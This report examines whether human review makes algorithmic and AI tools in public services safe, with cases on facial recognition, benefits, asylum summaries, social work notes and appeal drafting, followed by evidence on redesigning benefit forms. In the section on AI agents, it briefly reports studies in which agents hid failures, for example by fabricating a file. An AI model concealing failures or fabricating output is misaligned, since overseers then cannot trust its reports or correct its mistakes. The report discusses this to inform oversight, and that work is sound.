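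The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human operator's position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator takes the blame for an accident, even when they had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish developed the idea from accidents in aviation and nuclear power, where inquiries often focused on the last person to touch the controls.

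The Detroit investigators had some control, and a more careful detective could have looked for evidence of where Williams had been that day. Instead, the police put his photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had only watched the video, so her choice added very little to the computer's match. But detectives didn't choose the technology. Green points out that police leaders adopted it despite opposition and its known weakness at identifying Black faces, in the American city with the largest share of Black residents.

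The chief had also said that the system would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone. A source of leads can be useful despite a high error rate, provided the police check each one, but at 96% the checks have to be extraordinarily good. Suppose the system produces 100 matches, four of them correct, and investigators keep those four and reject 90% of the rest. Nearly ten innocent people would remain under suspicion alongside the four correct matches. Disciplining a detective over one of these ten cases would not prevent another from occurring soon.

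Green concludes that only a ban on police facial recognition would remedy the harm. When the city settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed to a less drastic rule that bars officers from arresting anyone based solely on a facial recognition match or a line-up that follows directly from one. This still relies on people to check the system's output, but the rule specifies what evidence they need, which is firmer guidance than an instruction to be careful.

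### Does review make faulty systems look safe?

Green argues that the promise of human review can itself do harm. When people worry that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair, the agency answers that an official will make the final decision. This eases the worry without changing the algorithm, and if reviewers can't reliably correct its mistakes, the public has gained only a false sense of security. Green cites Austria's employment service, which praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision but, when critics objected, described it as merely a "second opinion" that staff would review.

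Both descriptions could be true of a good tool that advises skilled staff. They become misleading when an agency uses one to justify buying the system and the other to avoid testing it. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* came close to this. It didn't understand how the scores were produced, but it allowed judges to see them because the judges had discretion.

It is harder to show that agencies would have rejected their systems if they couldn't have promised a reviewer. Robodebt went ahead after the government had removed most staff checks, and Michigan let MiDAS issue penalties by itself for almost two years. Governments will evidently introduce a bad system without a reviewer to reassure them. Green's argument applies best where the law or public opinion would otherwise block a system, because there the promise of review could well determine whether an agency adopts it.

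Human review can create a false sense of security, but Green rejects removing the reviewers, since that would leave people with the same faulty algorithm and nobody to correct it. Michigan increased human involvement, and since August 2015 trained staff have made every fraud decision and contacted the claimant or employer when they needed more information. This was probably an improvement, though it didn't make the decisions reliable. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified the agency's decision in 41% of cases. The error rate among all decisions was probably lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and hearings often bring out new facts.

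### Who should answer for the decision?

One reply to Green and Elish is that an official must answer for any decision that can take away someone's home, even if that official sometimes gets more blame than they deserve. Without a named official, the vendor can blame the agency's instructions, the agency can blame the software, and nobody has to correct the mistake.

Different people should answer for different parts of the decision. The reviewer can fairly answer for whether she read the file and followed up an obvious discrepancy. The official who approved the averaging rule should answer for the rule, and whoever set the caseload should answer for how long she had to review the file. In the Australian aged-care system, an assessor has no say over the funding level, so she should not be held responsible for it, even though she is the one who has to face the family.

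Senior officials seldom come forward voluntarily. It took a royal commission with powers to compel evidence to establish publicly who had known what about Robodebt. Michigan's unemployment agency reversed about 44,000 fraud findings, but its announcement of the final count named nobody who had approved the rules behind them. The agency's new head, Michelle Beebe, said at the time that she wanted to fix problems, "not to place blame or take credit", which was a sensible thing to tell staff whose help she needed to find the faults.

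## Can people check AI that writes documents or carries out tasks?

Agencies now use AI to write as well as to score. *General-purpose AI*, built on large language models, takes instructions in ordinary words, so the same model can summarise an interview, write up a meeting or draft a decision. A person can check each document before anyone acts on it, but checking a document is a different job from checking a score.

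When a system flags the cleaner's housing-benefit claim, the reviewer looks up the dates of her two payments, which the system didn't do. Suppose the agency stops her payments anyway, she appeals, and an AI model drafts the appeal decision from a 60-page file. Page 43 is a letter from her employer explaining that it pays staff every four weeks. The draft gives the correct payroll total and quotes the correct rule, but leaves out the letter. Every sentence about the evidence is true, yet the decision is wrong, and a reviewer who reads only the draft can't tell.

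### Why careful checking takes so long

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, focus mainly on policing but make a general argument that checking an AI-written analysis differs from checking a score. A reviewer given a score still has a separate job, weighing it against context the system lacks. An AI-written analysis replaces the reviewer's own. To find an error in it, she must already know the right analysis or work it out herself, in which case the AI has contributed little. Otherwise, she hasn't verified anything. Relins and Birks call it "incoherent" to promise both that automating analysis will save time and that human judgement will make it safe.

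Suppose a caseworker takes 120 minutes to decide an appeal and write the decision. She spends most of that time reading the file and working out what it shows. If AI writes the draft, she still needs 90 minutes to check it against the evidence. She could instead read the draft for 15 minutes and approve it if it seems sensible.

| | Staff time per appeal | Time saved per appeal | Time saved on 1,000 appeals |
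|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 120 minutes | – | – |
| AI draft, checked against the file | 90 minutes | 30 minutes | 500 hours |
| AI draft, read through | 15 minutes | 105 minutes | 1,750 hours |

The 15-minute check saves over three times as much staff time as the longer one, but it is too short to cover 60 pages of evidence. Caseworkers may not get to choose which check they do. If the agency budgets for the larger saving and cuts staff to match, it will have 250 hours left for 1,000 appeals, and every appeal will get the 15-minute check whatever the guidance requires.

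"Incoherent" is too strong, because careful checking in this example still saves a quarter of the time. Confirming an answer can also be much easier than finding it. If the draft cites page 43, the reviewer can turn to that page, but to learn what the draft leaves out she has to read the rest of the file. Checked drafts should also be compared with what staff write unaided, since a tired caseworker writing her own decision might overlook the letter too.

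Relins and Birks also warn that language models write fluent reasons for their conclusions that often don't reflect what produced the output. This problem is limited in a benefits decision, because a reviewer can test whether the file supports a stated reason without knowing how the model arrived at it. But good prose can hide a weak case, and a reviewer may not notice that the model favours one group of claimants if it gives a plausible reason each time.

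### Summaries of asylum interviews

Transcripts of British asylum interviews can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which decision-makers who had an AI summary spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing transcripts than a comparison group. This implies about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it.

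Before those decision-makers saw any summaries, technical specialists checked them all and removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete. The 23-minute saving is only in the decision-makers' time, so it would have been cancelled out if a specialist had spent 23 minutes checking each summary.

Even after this screening, 23% of the users surveyed weren't fully confident in the summaries, though that is only about six of 26 respondents. Byline Times (2025) cites a report by the news outlet Context that half of the caseworkers who tried the tool said it had given them wrong information. If the caseworkers were referring to the screened summaries, the specialists had missed errors too.

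The Home Office sampled decisions from both groups and found them of similar quality. This is somewhat reassuring, but a small pilot can easily miss a rare, serious mistake. The pilot was also too small to test fully whether outcomes changed for particular groups. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that nobody outside the Home Office knows how the faulty 9% divided by nationality, language or case complexity. If most of them came from interviews held through an interpreter, the error rate for those people would be much higher than the average.

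In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris (2026) said that the tool had gone into operation on 27 April and that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. If they do, a summary can save time only by helping them find their way around the transcript, which some users in the pilot said it did. But users may also have skipped pages, and because the pilot relied on their own logs, its data can't show how much of any time saved came from each. Asked how the department would keep faulty summaries away from caseworkers, Norris described quality checks on interviews and decisions and plans for collecting feedback, but no screening of each summary.

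The designers left references to the transcript out of the pilot summaries to keep the pilot simple. Some users said they saved very little time as a result. A second Home Office tool, which searched information about conditions in asylum seekers' home countries, did give references, and only 5% of those surveyed said they weren't confident in its accuracy. The tasks differed and the surveys were small, but references are an obvious improvement, at least for checking what a summary includes.

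### Notes of social workers' meetings

Social care staff in 85 UK local authorities use AI transcription tools, which record a conversation and can turn it into notes or an assessment, according to the charity CARE (2026). In 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 English and Scottish authorities about the tools, according to the advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026).

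Many social workers told the Institute that the tools saved them time. The Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government* describes similar enthusiasm for Minute, a tool the UK government built and tested with over 400 users in 22 councils. Some users said it had halved their note-taking time. These are users' own impressions of speed, and a fast tool can still write down the wrong thing. CARE mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the Institute found current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch".

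A social worker can check an AI-written note against her own memory of the meeting, which is a great advantage over a Home Office decision-maker with an unfamiliar transcript. If she reads the note that afternoon, she'll probably notice an invented remark about suicide. She is less likely to notice that the note omits something a child said quietly near the end, especially if she checks it days later and has forgotten what the child said. Playing back the recording of a one-hour meeting would take an hour, which is probably longer than she would have spent writing the note.

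The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the Institute's findings that the social workers took full responsibility for the tools' output, but had very different ideas of how reliable it was and what being the "human in the loop" involved. Some presumably check much less than others. Interviews can't establish how many errors get through, but a council could find out by having a second person compare a sample of notes with the recordings.

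An error in a note may also do harm much later. Relins and Birks describe an incident summary that seems like a minor convenience until a supervisor who wasn't at the meeting relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. The supervisor has no reason to doubt the official record.

*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking* (2026) describes a survey experiment with 1,127 carers in England. Slides from the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School report that people were quite happy with AI note-taking as long as a human checked the output. They probably expected the checker to catch the mistakes.

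### Draft rulings on unemployment appeals

Nevada's employment department has bought a Google AI system that drafts rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. After an official called a referee holds a hearing, the system writes the draft from the transcript and documents, and the referee must approve it.

The department's estimates of how long checking takes have grown. Its chief information officer said in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) that the draft took two minutes and the referee's check another three to five. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* gave official figures of five minutes for the draft and 10 to 30 for the check, compared with from 10 minutes to several hours without AI.

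On the newer figures, a simple appeal that takes 10 minutes by hand would take at least 15 with AI, while one that takes four hours by hand would take at most 35 minutes with AI. Nearly all the savings therefore come from long cases, which have the most to check. A hearing can last five hours. At ordinary speaking and reading speeds, its transcript would be about 45,000 words long and take about three hours to read.

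A critic in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* argues that the hoped-for saving "only happens if the review is very cursory". But the referee ran the hearing, so she can check the draft against her memory of the witnesses without rereading all their testimony, though the critic would clearly be right if she were new to the case. She could also take a minute or two to write down her own decision before opening the draft. This would expose any draft that reached a different result, but not one that reached the same result for bad reasons.

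The referee is in a weaker position to check the law. During testing, the system sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and didn't gather information from all the documents, although the department's director said it had fixed both faults. The chief information officer suggested that the AI might find a law the referee had never seen, and that she could simply verify it. Looking up a cited law is quick, but making sure no other law applies means doing the research that the system replaced.

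The contract requires at least 90% of the system's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. A system that barely met this standard would give referees 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000. Claimants could help find them, since they know which documents they sent in. But *The Nevada Independent* reports that the department doesn't need their consent, and its opinion piece *Wrong answers, faster* adds that they can't opt out and may not know AI is involved.

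*Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's entry for a technology award, calls the system "human-centered" because it supports referees and leaves them the final decision. The entry claims that the system cut turnaround times by up to 75%. That figure can't come from routine use, because the department was still testing the system on old appeals in March 2026.

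### Sorting consultation responses

Checking AI takes much less work when a large job is split into small, separate pieces. The UK government holds about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult, which proposes a list of themes for each question and then assigns themes to every response. Officials can edit the list and correct the assignments.

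*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested Consult, an AI tool that assigns themes to consultation responses, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Reviewers took a median of 23 seconds to check a response and left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses. They can check quickly because the whole response is usually a short paragraph on the same screen, so they can see both what Consult got wrong and what it missed.

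Makinson and colleagues measured agreement with an F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing themes. If Consult assigns two themes and the reviewer adds a third, the score is 0.8. The average was 0.76, compared with 0.81 between two human reviewers in an earlier test. But reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own, which may have raised their agreement with it.

Consult missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones. Reviewers added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times. They also marked 793 responses as containing something outside the list of themes, while Consult marked 47. Some of the 793 were not real gaps, because reviewers sometimes overlooked an existing theme or used the label for generally negative comments.

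Most individual errors hardly matter, because officials mainly use the ranking of themes, and themes moved by about one place on average. In Makinson and colleagues' example question, however, the top two themes swapped places. Consult counted the first theme 318 times and the second 277 times, while the reviewers counted them 250 and 329 times. Officials who rely on the ranking can also miss a serious point that only three people raised, such as an injury from a particular treatment.

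Later the government used Consult on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results. If that is total staff time, the experts can't have read every response. At 23 seconds each, they would have covered about 3,400, or 7%. Consult's agreement scores with two groups of experts were 0.79 and 0.82, while the two groups scored 0.74 with each other. With agreement that close, checking a sample is reasonable. The UK government plans to use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response.

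Consult is also evidence against part of Relins and Birks's case. They argue that accuracy has no settled meaning for general-purpose AI, however narrow the tool built on it. They recommend that police stop using such models operationally until researchers have methods for testing them on particular police tasks. Consult uses a large language model, yet its evaluators could measure its accuracy because they asked it to choose from a fixed list. An agency can make AI easier to test by asking for less open-ended output. Relins and Birks's argument is stronger for the theme list itself, which has no single right answer and which reviewers found slow and mentally demanding to check.

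A planning tool also shows that people can confirm what an AI system finds more easily than they can search for what it missed. British councils must publish planning documents but remove personal information first. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) describes a system that lists the names, addresses and signatures it finds so that an officer can confirm each one. In a controlled test, the median time per document fell from 65 seconds to 35, and staff accepted 92% of the suggestions. The system found 96% of the personal information. To find the other 4%, officers would have to read the documents.

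### AI agents that carry out tasks

AI agents can take actions as well as write. A housing-benefit agent might compare payroll records, write to employers, correct claims and send letters to households. If a person had to approve every step as a safeguard, an agent handling 200 claims a day, with 15 steps each, would generate 3,000 requests a day. Answering them at 10 seconds each would take more than eight hours, and 10 seconds is too short to check much.

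Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving requests but stop paying attention to them. A single step may also look harmless out of context. "Update monthly income to 2,000 euros" looks routine unless the reviewer knows that the agent misread two paydays nine steps earlier. Reviewers can't always rely on the agent's own account either, because in some studies agents have concealed failures, for example by fabricating a file.

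Mitchell and colleagues propose using people's attention where it is most useful. The agency would set limits on what the agent may do without approval, let software check anything that needs no judgement, and have the agent finish a whole piece of work before a person reviews all the changes at once. The housing-benefit agent could prepare all 200 cases but could not change a payment or send a letter. The reviewer would then have two and a half minutes for each case instead of 10 seconds for each step. That is too short for a complicated case, but enough to look at two payment dates.

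Their other proposals are meant to keep reviewers alert and skilled. Reviewers would record their own view of important decisions before seeing the agent's, take breaks, and regularly do the work without AI. The agency would plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. It would also drop productivity targets that reward quick approval.

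These measures have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse, and that people may dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less. Much of the evidence about agents comes from early studies and users' own accounts, and the paper calls for research to test its proposals. The case for limiting what an agent can do, for example by not letting it stop payments, is stronger because such limits don't depend on anybody staying alert.

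### When the AI makes fewer mistakes

Models have improved a great deal since the Home Office's 2024 pilot, and a summariser built on a current one would probably make fewer errors. This changes the value of checking. Suppose that a 15-minute check of an appeal decision catches 20% of serious errors and a 90-minute check catches 80%, and that neither adds new ones. For 1,000 drafts:

| Serious errors in the drafts | Left after 15-minute checks | Left after 90-minute checks | Extra hours of checking per extra error caught |
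|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 64 | 16 | 26 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 208 |

Quick checks of the better model's drafts leave fewer errors than careful checks of the worse model's drafts. The better model would leave fewer errors even if reviewers stopped reading its drafts, because only 10 of them were wrong. A more accurate model can therefore protect claimants better than more careful review can. It also makes careful review much harder to justify on cost.

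However, reviewers get worse at catching the errors that remain. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports research in which people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. For example, a caseworker who has approved many good drafts in a row may barely read the next one. Mitchell and colleagues add that staff lose the skills they need to take over because they seldom practise them.

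The agency also has to know that its error rate is 1%. Carefully checking a random sample of 500 drafts would take 750 hours and find about four of the five expected errors. Even then, the error rate could be much higher among claimants who need an interpreter without this being visible in the average.

An agency can check some drafts more carefully than others. If 300 of the 1,000 drafts would refuse an appeal, it could give each of those the 90-minute check and spend 15 minutes on each of the others. This would take 625 hours, compared with 2,000 without AI. Some people would wrongly win their appeals, which costs public money, but nobody would lose their rent money because of a draft that no one had compared with the file.

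## What does human-centred redesign involve, and what has it achieved?

The main argument for human-centred redesign is that many harms start with choices an agency makes before any AI system or reviewer sees a case. A reviewer who reads an entire appeal file can correct one decision, but can't change the form that misled the claimant or the rule that made the claimant look dishonest, so the same mistakes will recur in later appeals.

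The problem at Michigan's unemployment agency was a rule, and investigators repeated the MiDAS computer's wage-averaging error. Sometimes the problem is a form. The Michigan Department of Health and Human Services (MDHHS) is a separate agency that handles food assistance and health cover for people on low incomes. It used to ask applicants for their children's dates of conception, according to Michigan Public's *How Michigan used “human-centric” design to make its public benefits process* (2019). A caseworker could check that someone had answered the question but couldn't remove it.

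An agency can also choose the wrong problem. One project in the Cambridgeshire dialogue, run by ai@cam, uses machine learning to predict which council homes will need repairs. A participant with freezing rooms and bad windows replied that tenants already report such problems, "but then nothing happens". Checking the predictions more carefully would not get the reported repairs done.

Redesign does less about problems that come up only once, so an agency still needs people who can judge individual cases.

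### Administrative burden

Researchers use the term *administrative burden* for the time, effort and stress people face when they need a public service. *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?* (Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues, 2022) divides it into three parts, drawing on work by Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, among others. *Learning costs* are the effort of finding out that a benefit exists and whether you qualify. *Compliance costs* include filling in forms and collecting documents. *Psychological costs* include stigma, stress and distrust, for example when a letter offering free money from the government looks like a scam.

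A wrongful flag adds to all three. The cleaner in the housing-benefit example has to work out what the agency thinks she did, find her payslips, and worry about the rent while she waits.

Administrative burden also keeps people from claiming at all. About one in five eligible American households don't claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment low-paid workers get by filing a tax return. Better review of flagged claims doesn't help these households, because they have no claim to review.

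Some economists have defended a certain amount of burden. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, describe the theory that "ordeals" such as long forms can be useful because they deter people who don't really need the money. The opposing theory is that poverty leaves people with less attention for paperwork, so the forms put off those who need help most. Which theory is right matters to a design team because it affects who benefits from a shorter form.

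### The steps of a redesign

*Preparing for Human-Centered Redesign* (Sullivan, Soka and colleagues, 2021) describes the method that MDHHS used with Civilla, a nonprofit design studio that helped write the guide.

The team starts with the agency's own records, such as how many applications fail, why they fail, and why people call. It then watches residents fill in forms and staff process them, interviews both groups, and completes the forms itself. It puts the findings into a "journey map" of everything a person has to do from start to finish. In Missouri, the applications for the main programmes came to 63 pages. The research in Civilla and Missouri DSS's *Missouri Benefits* led to proposals for one combined form, a standard interview guide for staff and simpler document checks.

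At the housing-benefit agency, the records might show 600 wrongful flags but not what caused them. A researcher sitting beside the cleaner would see her stop at the "monthly income" box and reach for a calculator.

Next, the team chooses the outcome it wants to improve. "Fewer wrongful flags" is a poor goal by itself, because the agency could achieve it by switching off the flagging system and letting overpayments grow. "The right amount, on time" is a better goal because it covers both wrongful flags and overpayments. The team also has to record the starting figures at this stage, since it can't measure them after the form has changed.

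It can then go through the process and remove whatever doesn't help. Lawyers belong on the team to separate what the law requires from what the agency asks out of habit. According to Civilla's entry for the Better Future Awards, MDHHS shortened its form by 80% without any change to laws or rules.

This is the best point to decide whether to use AI, because the team now knows what problem is left. *The Future of Government Services in an AI-Powered World*, by the nonprofit Code for America, suggests asking whether AI makes something newly possible and whether the agency can manage the risks. Code for America typically prefers a simpler tool if it can do the job. Once the housing-benefit form asks about paydays, comparing reported income with payroll records is simple arithmetic that ordinary software can do and explain. AI might still help to read photographed payslips from people whose employers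 are missing from those records.

The team may also decide against AI earlier, if the research shows that the delay is somewhere AI can't help, as with the council repairs. It may do so later if a test shows that the AI tool does no better than the new form alone.

Testing starts with rough versions that are easy to discard. Sullivan and colleagues advise agencies to plan for three or four rounds of user testing for each component. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Gap in user understanding*, a scenario for Australian officials, describes what can happen without this testing. A small technical team and a vendor develop a chatbot without consulting citizens or frontline staff. They learn only in the pilot that it doesn't recognise diverse accents, and that it gives a vague answer when someone asks why they need to provide a document.

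After testing, the agency tries the new version in a few places, compares the results with its starting figures, and revises it. MDHHS (2018) piloted its new application in two offices, where nearly 400 clients discussed how to improve it. It then trained 5,000 frontline staff, with colleagues as trainers, and more than 3,000 people at community organisations that help residents apply.

Redesign is slow. MDHHS and Civilla worked on the application for more than two years. Sullivan and colleagues recommend a project leader who can give the work at least half their time, and a team that includes a lawyer, a data analyst and a designer. An agency that is wrongly stopping payments can't wait two years, so it may need to add reviewers or pause suspensions during the redesign.

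### Trials of simpler letters and help with applications

The strongest evidence comes from randomised trials, but none of those described here involved AI. They tested the kinds of change a design team might make, rather than the whole process of research and testing.

For *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) worked with the US tax agency, the IRS, to write to 35,050 Californians who had filed a tax return and appeared eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), but hadn't claimed it after one reminder. To get the money, people only had to sign a worksheet and post it back in a stamped envelope. The researchers randomly varied the mailing. Some people received a dense two-page notice instead of a clear one-page version, and some received a longer worksheet with extra questions about conditions they already met, according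 to their tax records.

Simplification raised the share of people who claimed the credit from 14% to 23%. Putting its possible size in the headline of the simple notice raised the share further, to 31%. Messages meant to reduce stigma, or to reassure people about the time the worksheet took and the penalties for mistakes, made no difference.

The credit was worth about $500 on average to people whose income was around $14,000, so a few needless questions or a badly laid-out page can cost someone a substantial sum. The effect on the whole programme would be smaller, because many eligible people don't file a tax return and would never get the letter. Bhargava and Manoli estimated that sending the best versions to everyone who files but doesn't claim would reduce the share of eligible people missing out from 25% to 22%.

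Finkelstein and Notowidigdo tested how much personal help adds to the effect of a letter. Their trial covered about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible for food benefits but weren't receiving them. One group got a letter and a reminder postcard with the state's telephone number. Another got almost the same letter with the number of a nonprofit, whose staff filled in the application with callers and helped them collect documents. A third group got nothing.

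| | No letter | Letter | Letter and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled within nine months | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| Average monthly benefit of those who enrolled | $146 | $115 | $101 |
| Cost per extra person enrolled | – | $20 | $60 |

In both groups that got a letter, about 30% of people called, so the difference in enrolment between them came from what happened during and after the call. Among callers, 45% enrolled with help and 23% without it. About 90% of the effect remained after 23 months.

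Adding help to the letter cost more per additional enrolment than it appears to in the table. It cost about $6 more per person contacted than the letter alone and enrolled seven more people in every 100, or roughly $85 per additional person enrolled. That is still small compared with the average benefit of about $1,300 a year.

The second row of the table shows that the average food benefit fell. Poorer people get larger benefits, so this means that the letters and the help attracted people who were somewhat better off than those who enrol unprompted. They were also healthier, and more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language. This supports the theory that burdens screen out less needy people. But they were less needy only by comparison, since everyone in the trial was on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The total paid in food benefits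 each month roughly doubled, from under $9,000 to about $18,000 for every 1,000 people.

Bhargava and Manoli found the opposite, that simplification helped the lowest earners most. The two trials covered different benefits and people, so both results may be right. A clearer letter helps people who open it and get stuck, but not those who never open it. In Pennsylvania, the 70% who didn't call looked needier than those who did.

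A letter can do little if it doesn't remove the obstacle people face. In six trials in California in 2018 and 2019, with over a million observations in total, Linos and colleagues sent letters and text messages about the EITC to people who might not be filing tax returns. They varied the wording, sender and design, and in some trials offered free help with the return. Many recipients visited the linked websites, but no version had a meaningful effect on how many people filed a return or claimed the credit. The obstacle was probably the tax return itself, which most of these people had no other reason to complete.

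### Michigan's benefits form

The best-known redesign of a whole benefits application also did not involve AI. The old MDHHS form had 42 pages, and together with the other forms for the state's five main programmes it totalled 64 pages and about 1,000 questions. In January 2018 the agency replaced them all with one form of 18 pages and 213 questions. The widely quoted 80% cut is in words and questions, while the main form's page count fell by 57%.

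In the pilot offices, applicants took 20 minutes on average to complete the new form, compared with 45 for the old one. Staff spent 20 minutes less on each application, including the time they needed to correct mistakes and ask for missing information. The agency moved some questions about complex cases from the form to the caseworker's interview, so people with simple cases no longer had to read questions that didn't concern them. Staff time fell even with these added interview questions.

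MDHHS then redesigned the forms that people complete at least once a year to keep their benefits. It pre-filled them with information from each person's file and automatically verified details against documents it already held. Sullivan and colleagues report that in the pilot the share of forms that arrived on time rose from 75% to 95%, residents' errors fell by 60%, and successful renewals rose by 15%. They estimate that caseworkers save 200,000 hours a year, which would be a working week for each of the 5,000 staff MDHHS trained on the new application.

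These figures compare results before and after the change, and they come from the agency and its designers. That is a minor weakness for completion time, because cutting four-fifths of the questions is an obvious reason for it to fall. It matters more for successful renewals, which could also have risen because the economy changed or staff paid extra attention during the pilot. But renewals are the better measure of what happens to people, since someone can finish a form in 20 minutes and still not get the benefit.

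Another Michigan pilot shows why it helps to look at more than one measure. Code for America's *Safety Net Services Built for Outcomes* describes a two-month trial of text messages between clients and caseworkers, meant to help people send in their documents. Decisions came faster and the agency approved more applications. But the share of applications it refused because documents were missing hardly changed, so if the texts worked, they don't seem to have worked as the designers expected.

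Seattle has tried to make it easier for residents to find out about benefits as well as apply for them. Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard publication, reports that residents often knew about the city's discount on utility bills but not that they also qualified for help with childcare or food. Each programme had its own website or paper form, so people who helped residents apply had to keep lists of their clients' logins. The city worked with residents, community groups and programme managers to make a shared application that reuses people's information. The City of Seattle's *CiviForm* reports that application time fell from 30 minutes to seven and that there have been more than 50,000 applications since 2021. The number of applications doesn't show how many applicants would otherwise have missed out.

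### Removing the application

An agency with good enough records may not need an application. Bhargava and Manoli mention that the IRS once paid the EITC automatically to people who had filed a return and seemed eligible but hadn't claimed it. An estimate from that period put take-up among people with children at 80–86%. In 2005, when people had to claim, it was 81%. Too much else changed in between for this comparison to show whether automatic payment helped, but it gives no sign of a large effect.

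Automatic payment also reaches only the people an agency knows about. In 2005, 25% of eligible people missed out on the EITC. About 16 percentage points of that were people who hadn't filed a return, and the other 9 were people who had, so paying every eligible filer automatically would still have left most of the gap. And if the records are wrong, the agency pays the wrong people and may later ask for the money back.

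Governments have gone further with criminal records. Under older American laws, someone who wanted to seal a conviction had to hire a lawyer, pay a fee, file a petition and sometimes appear in court (Brennan Center, 2025). *Clean Slate, Dirty Data* (Chien, 2025) finds that around half of US states now require eligible records to be cleared automatically. Michigan began doing so on 11 April 2023 and cleared more than a million records that day. Safe & Just Michigan's *Clean Slate Turns Five* (2026) reports that nearly a million people have had part of their record cleared and more than 300,000 have had all of it cleared. Delaware's first automatic batch covered over 64,000 cases, more than three times as many as the state processed in 2025, according to CoastTV.

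Michigan's police do this with a "rules engine", software that applies the legal conditions to each record. This is automation, but not AI in the sense of a model that learns from data. It depends on accurate records, and Chien warns of data problems and of how little research there is on the results. The totals can also be unclear. Bridge Michigan reports a police figure of about 1.58 million, but describes it as convictions in the headline and as people in the text. The figure fits the other numbers better if it counts convictions.

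The redesign has been very successful at clearing eligible records without making people do paperwork, but its results in helping people find work are disappointing. In *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, Agan, Garin and colleagues found that clearing an existing record didn't improve people's employment on average, except in gig work through online platforms. They suggest that a record damages someone's career early on, and that this damage is hard to undo later.

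*Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2023) examined a related change in California, where officials reduced some people's felonies to lesser offences without anyone having to ask. Those who had probably requested the reduction did better at work afterwards, but those who received it automatically did not, and telling some of them about it made no difference. This is probably because people who apply are already more determined or better placed to find work. If researchers had studied only applicants, they would have wrongly attributed that advantage to the reduction.

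The Clean Slate Initiative's *New Research on the Labor Market Impacts of Clearing Non-Conviction Records* notes that the Pennsylvania evidence concerned cases that hadn't ended in a conviction, so it may be of little use for judging the effects of clearing convictions there. A clear record could also help someone rent a flat, which employment figures don't measure. But a design team that had promised jobs would need to reconsider its plan.

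### AI tools designed with users

There is much less evidence about AI tools that agencies have designed in this way. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, warns that governments are introducing AI into public services considerably faster than they are robustly evaluating it. Code for America describes several uses in benefits, such as AI that reads an applicant's documents and requests only the missing information, or that translates official letters and rewrites them in plain language. These could reduce the work of learning about benefits and complying with their requirements, but they are proposals with no results so far.

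Some council staff who used Minute, the British note-taking tool, said it saved them time, but we can't tell from this whether the people they met got better help.

The Colorado trial of a child-protection risk score measured what happened to the children, and the results were fairly encouraging. But it compared having the score with not having it, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the agency's efforts to fit the tool to its staff's work. It also didn't test designing a tool with families.

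An agency that gives its benefits advisers an AI assistant could copy the Colorado method by making the assistant available for a random half of enquiries, then checking whether each household later received everything it was entitled to. Time saved on calls is a poor substitute for this check. Suppose the assistant shortens a 20-minute call to 15 minutes but leads advisers to miss one more entitlement in every 50 calls. Over 1,000 calls, the agency would save 83 hours, but 20 households would lose money without knowing it.

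### Can other people guess what claimants want?

A team short of time may skip the interviews and guess what claimants want. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) tested how well people make such guesses. In the first of three studies, 987 Americans considered a choice between a public servant, who would take eight weeks to decide a benefit claim, and an AI system, which would be one to six weeks faster but wrongly reject more people. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some answered for themselves, while others predicted the other group's answers, with people on benefits predicting for people not on them and vice versa.

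People on benefits were on average 5.9 points less willing to let AI decide than people not on benefits. Those not on benefits overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points. A second study, of 1,462 people in Britain, offered money for accurate predictions, but people not on benefits still guessed 4.2 points too high. Claimants' guesses about everyone else were only 0.9 points out, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Having claimed another benefit in the past, or knowing a claimant, didn't noticeably improve people's predictions.

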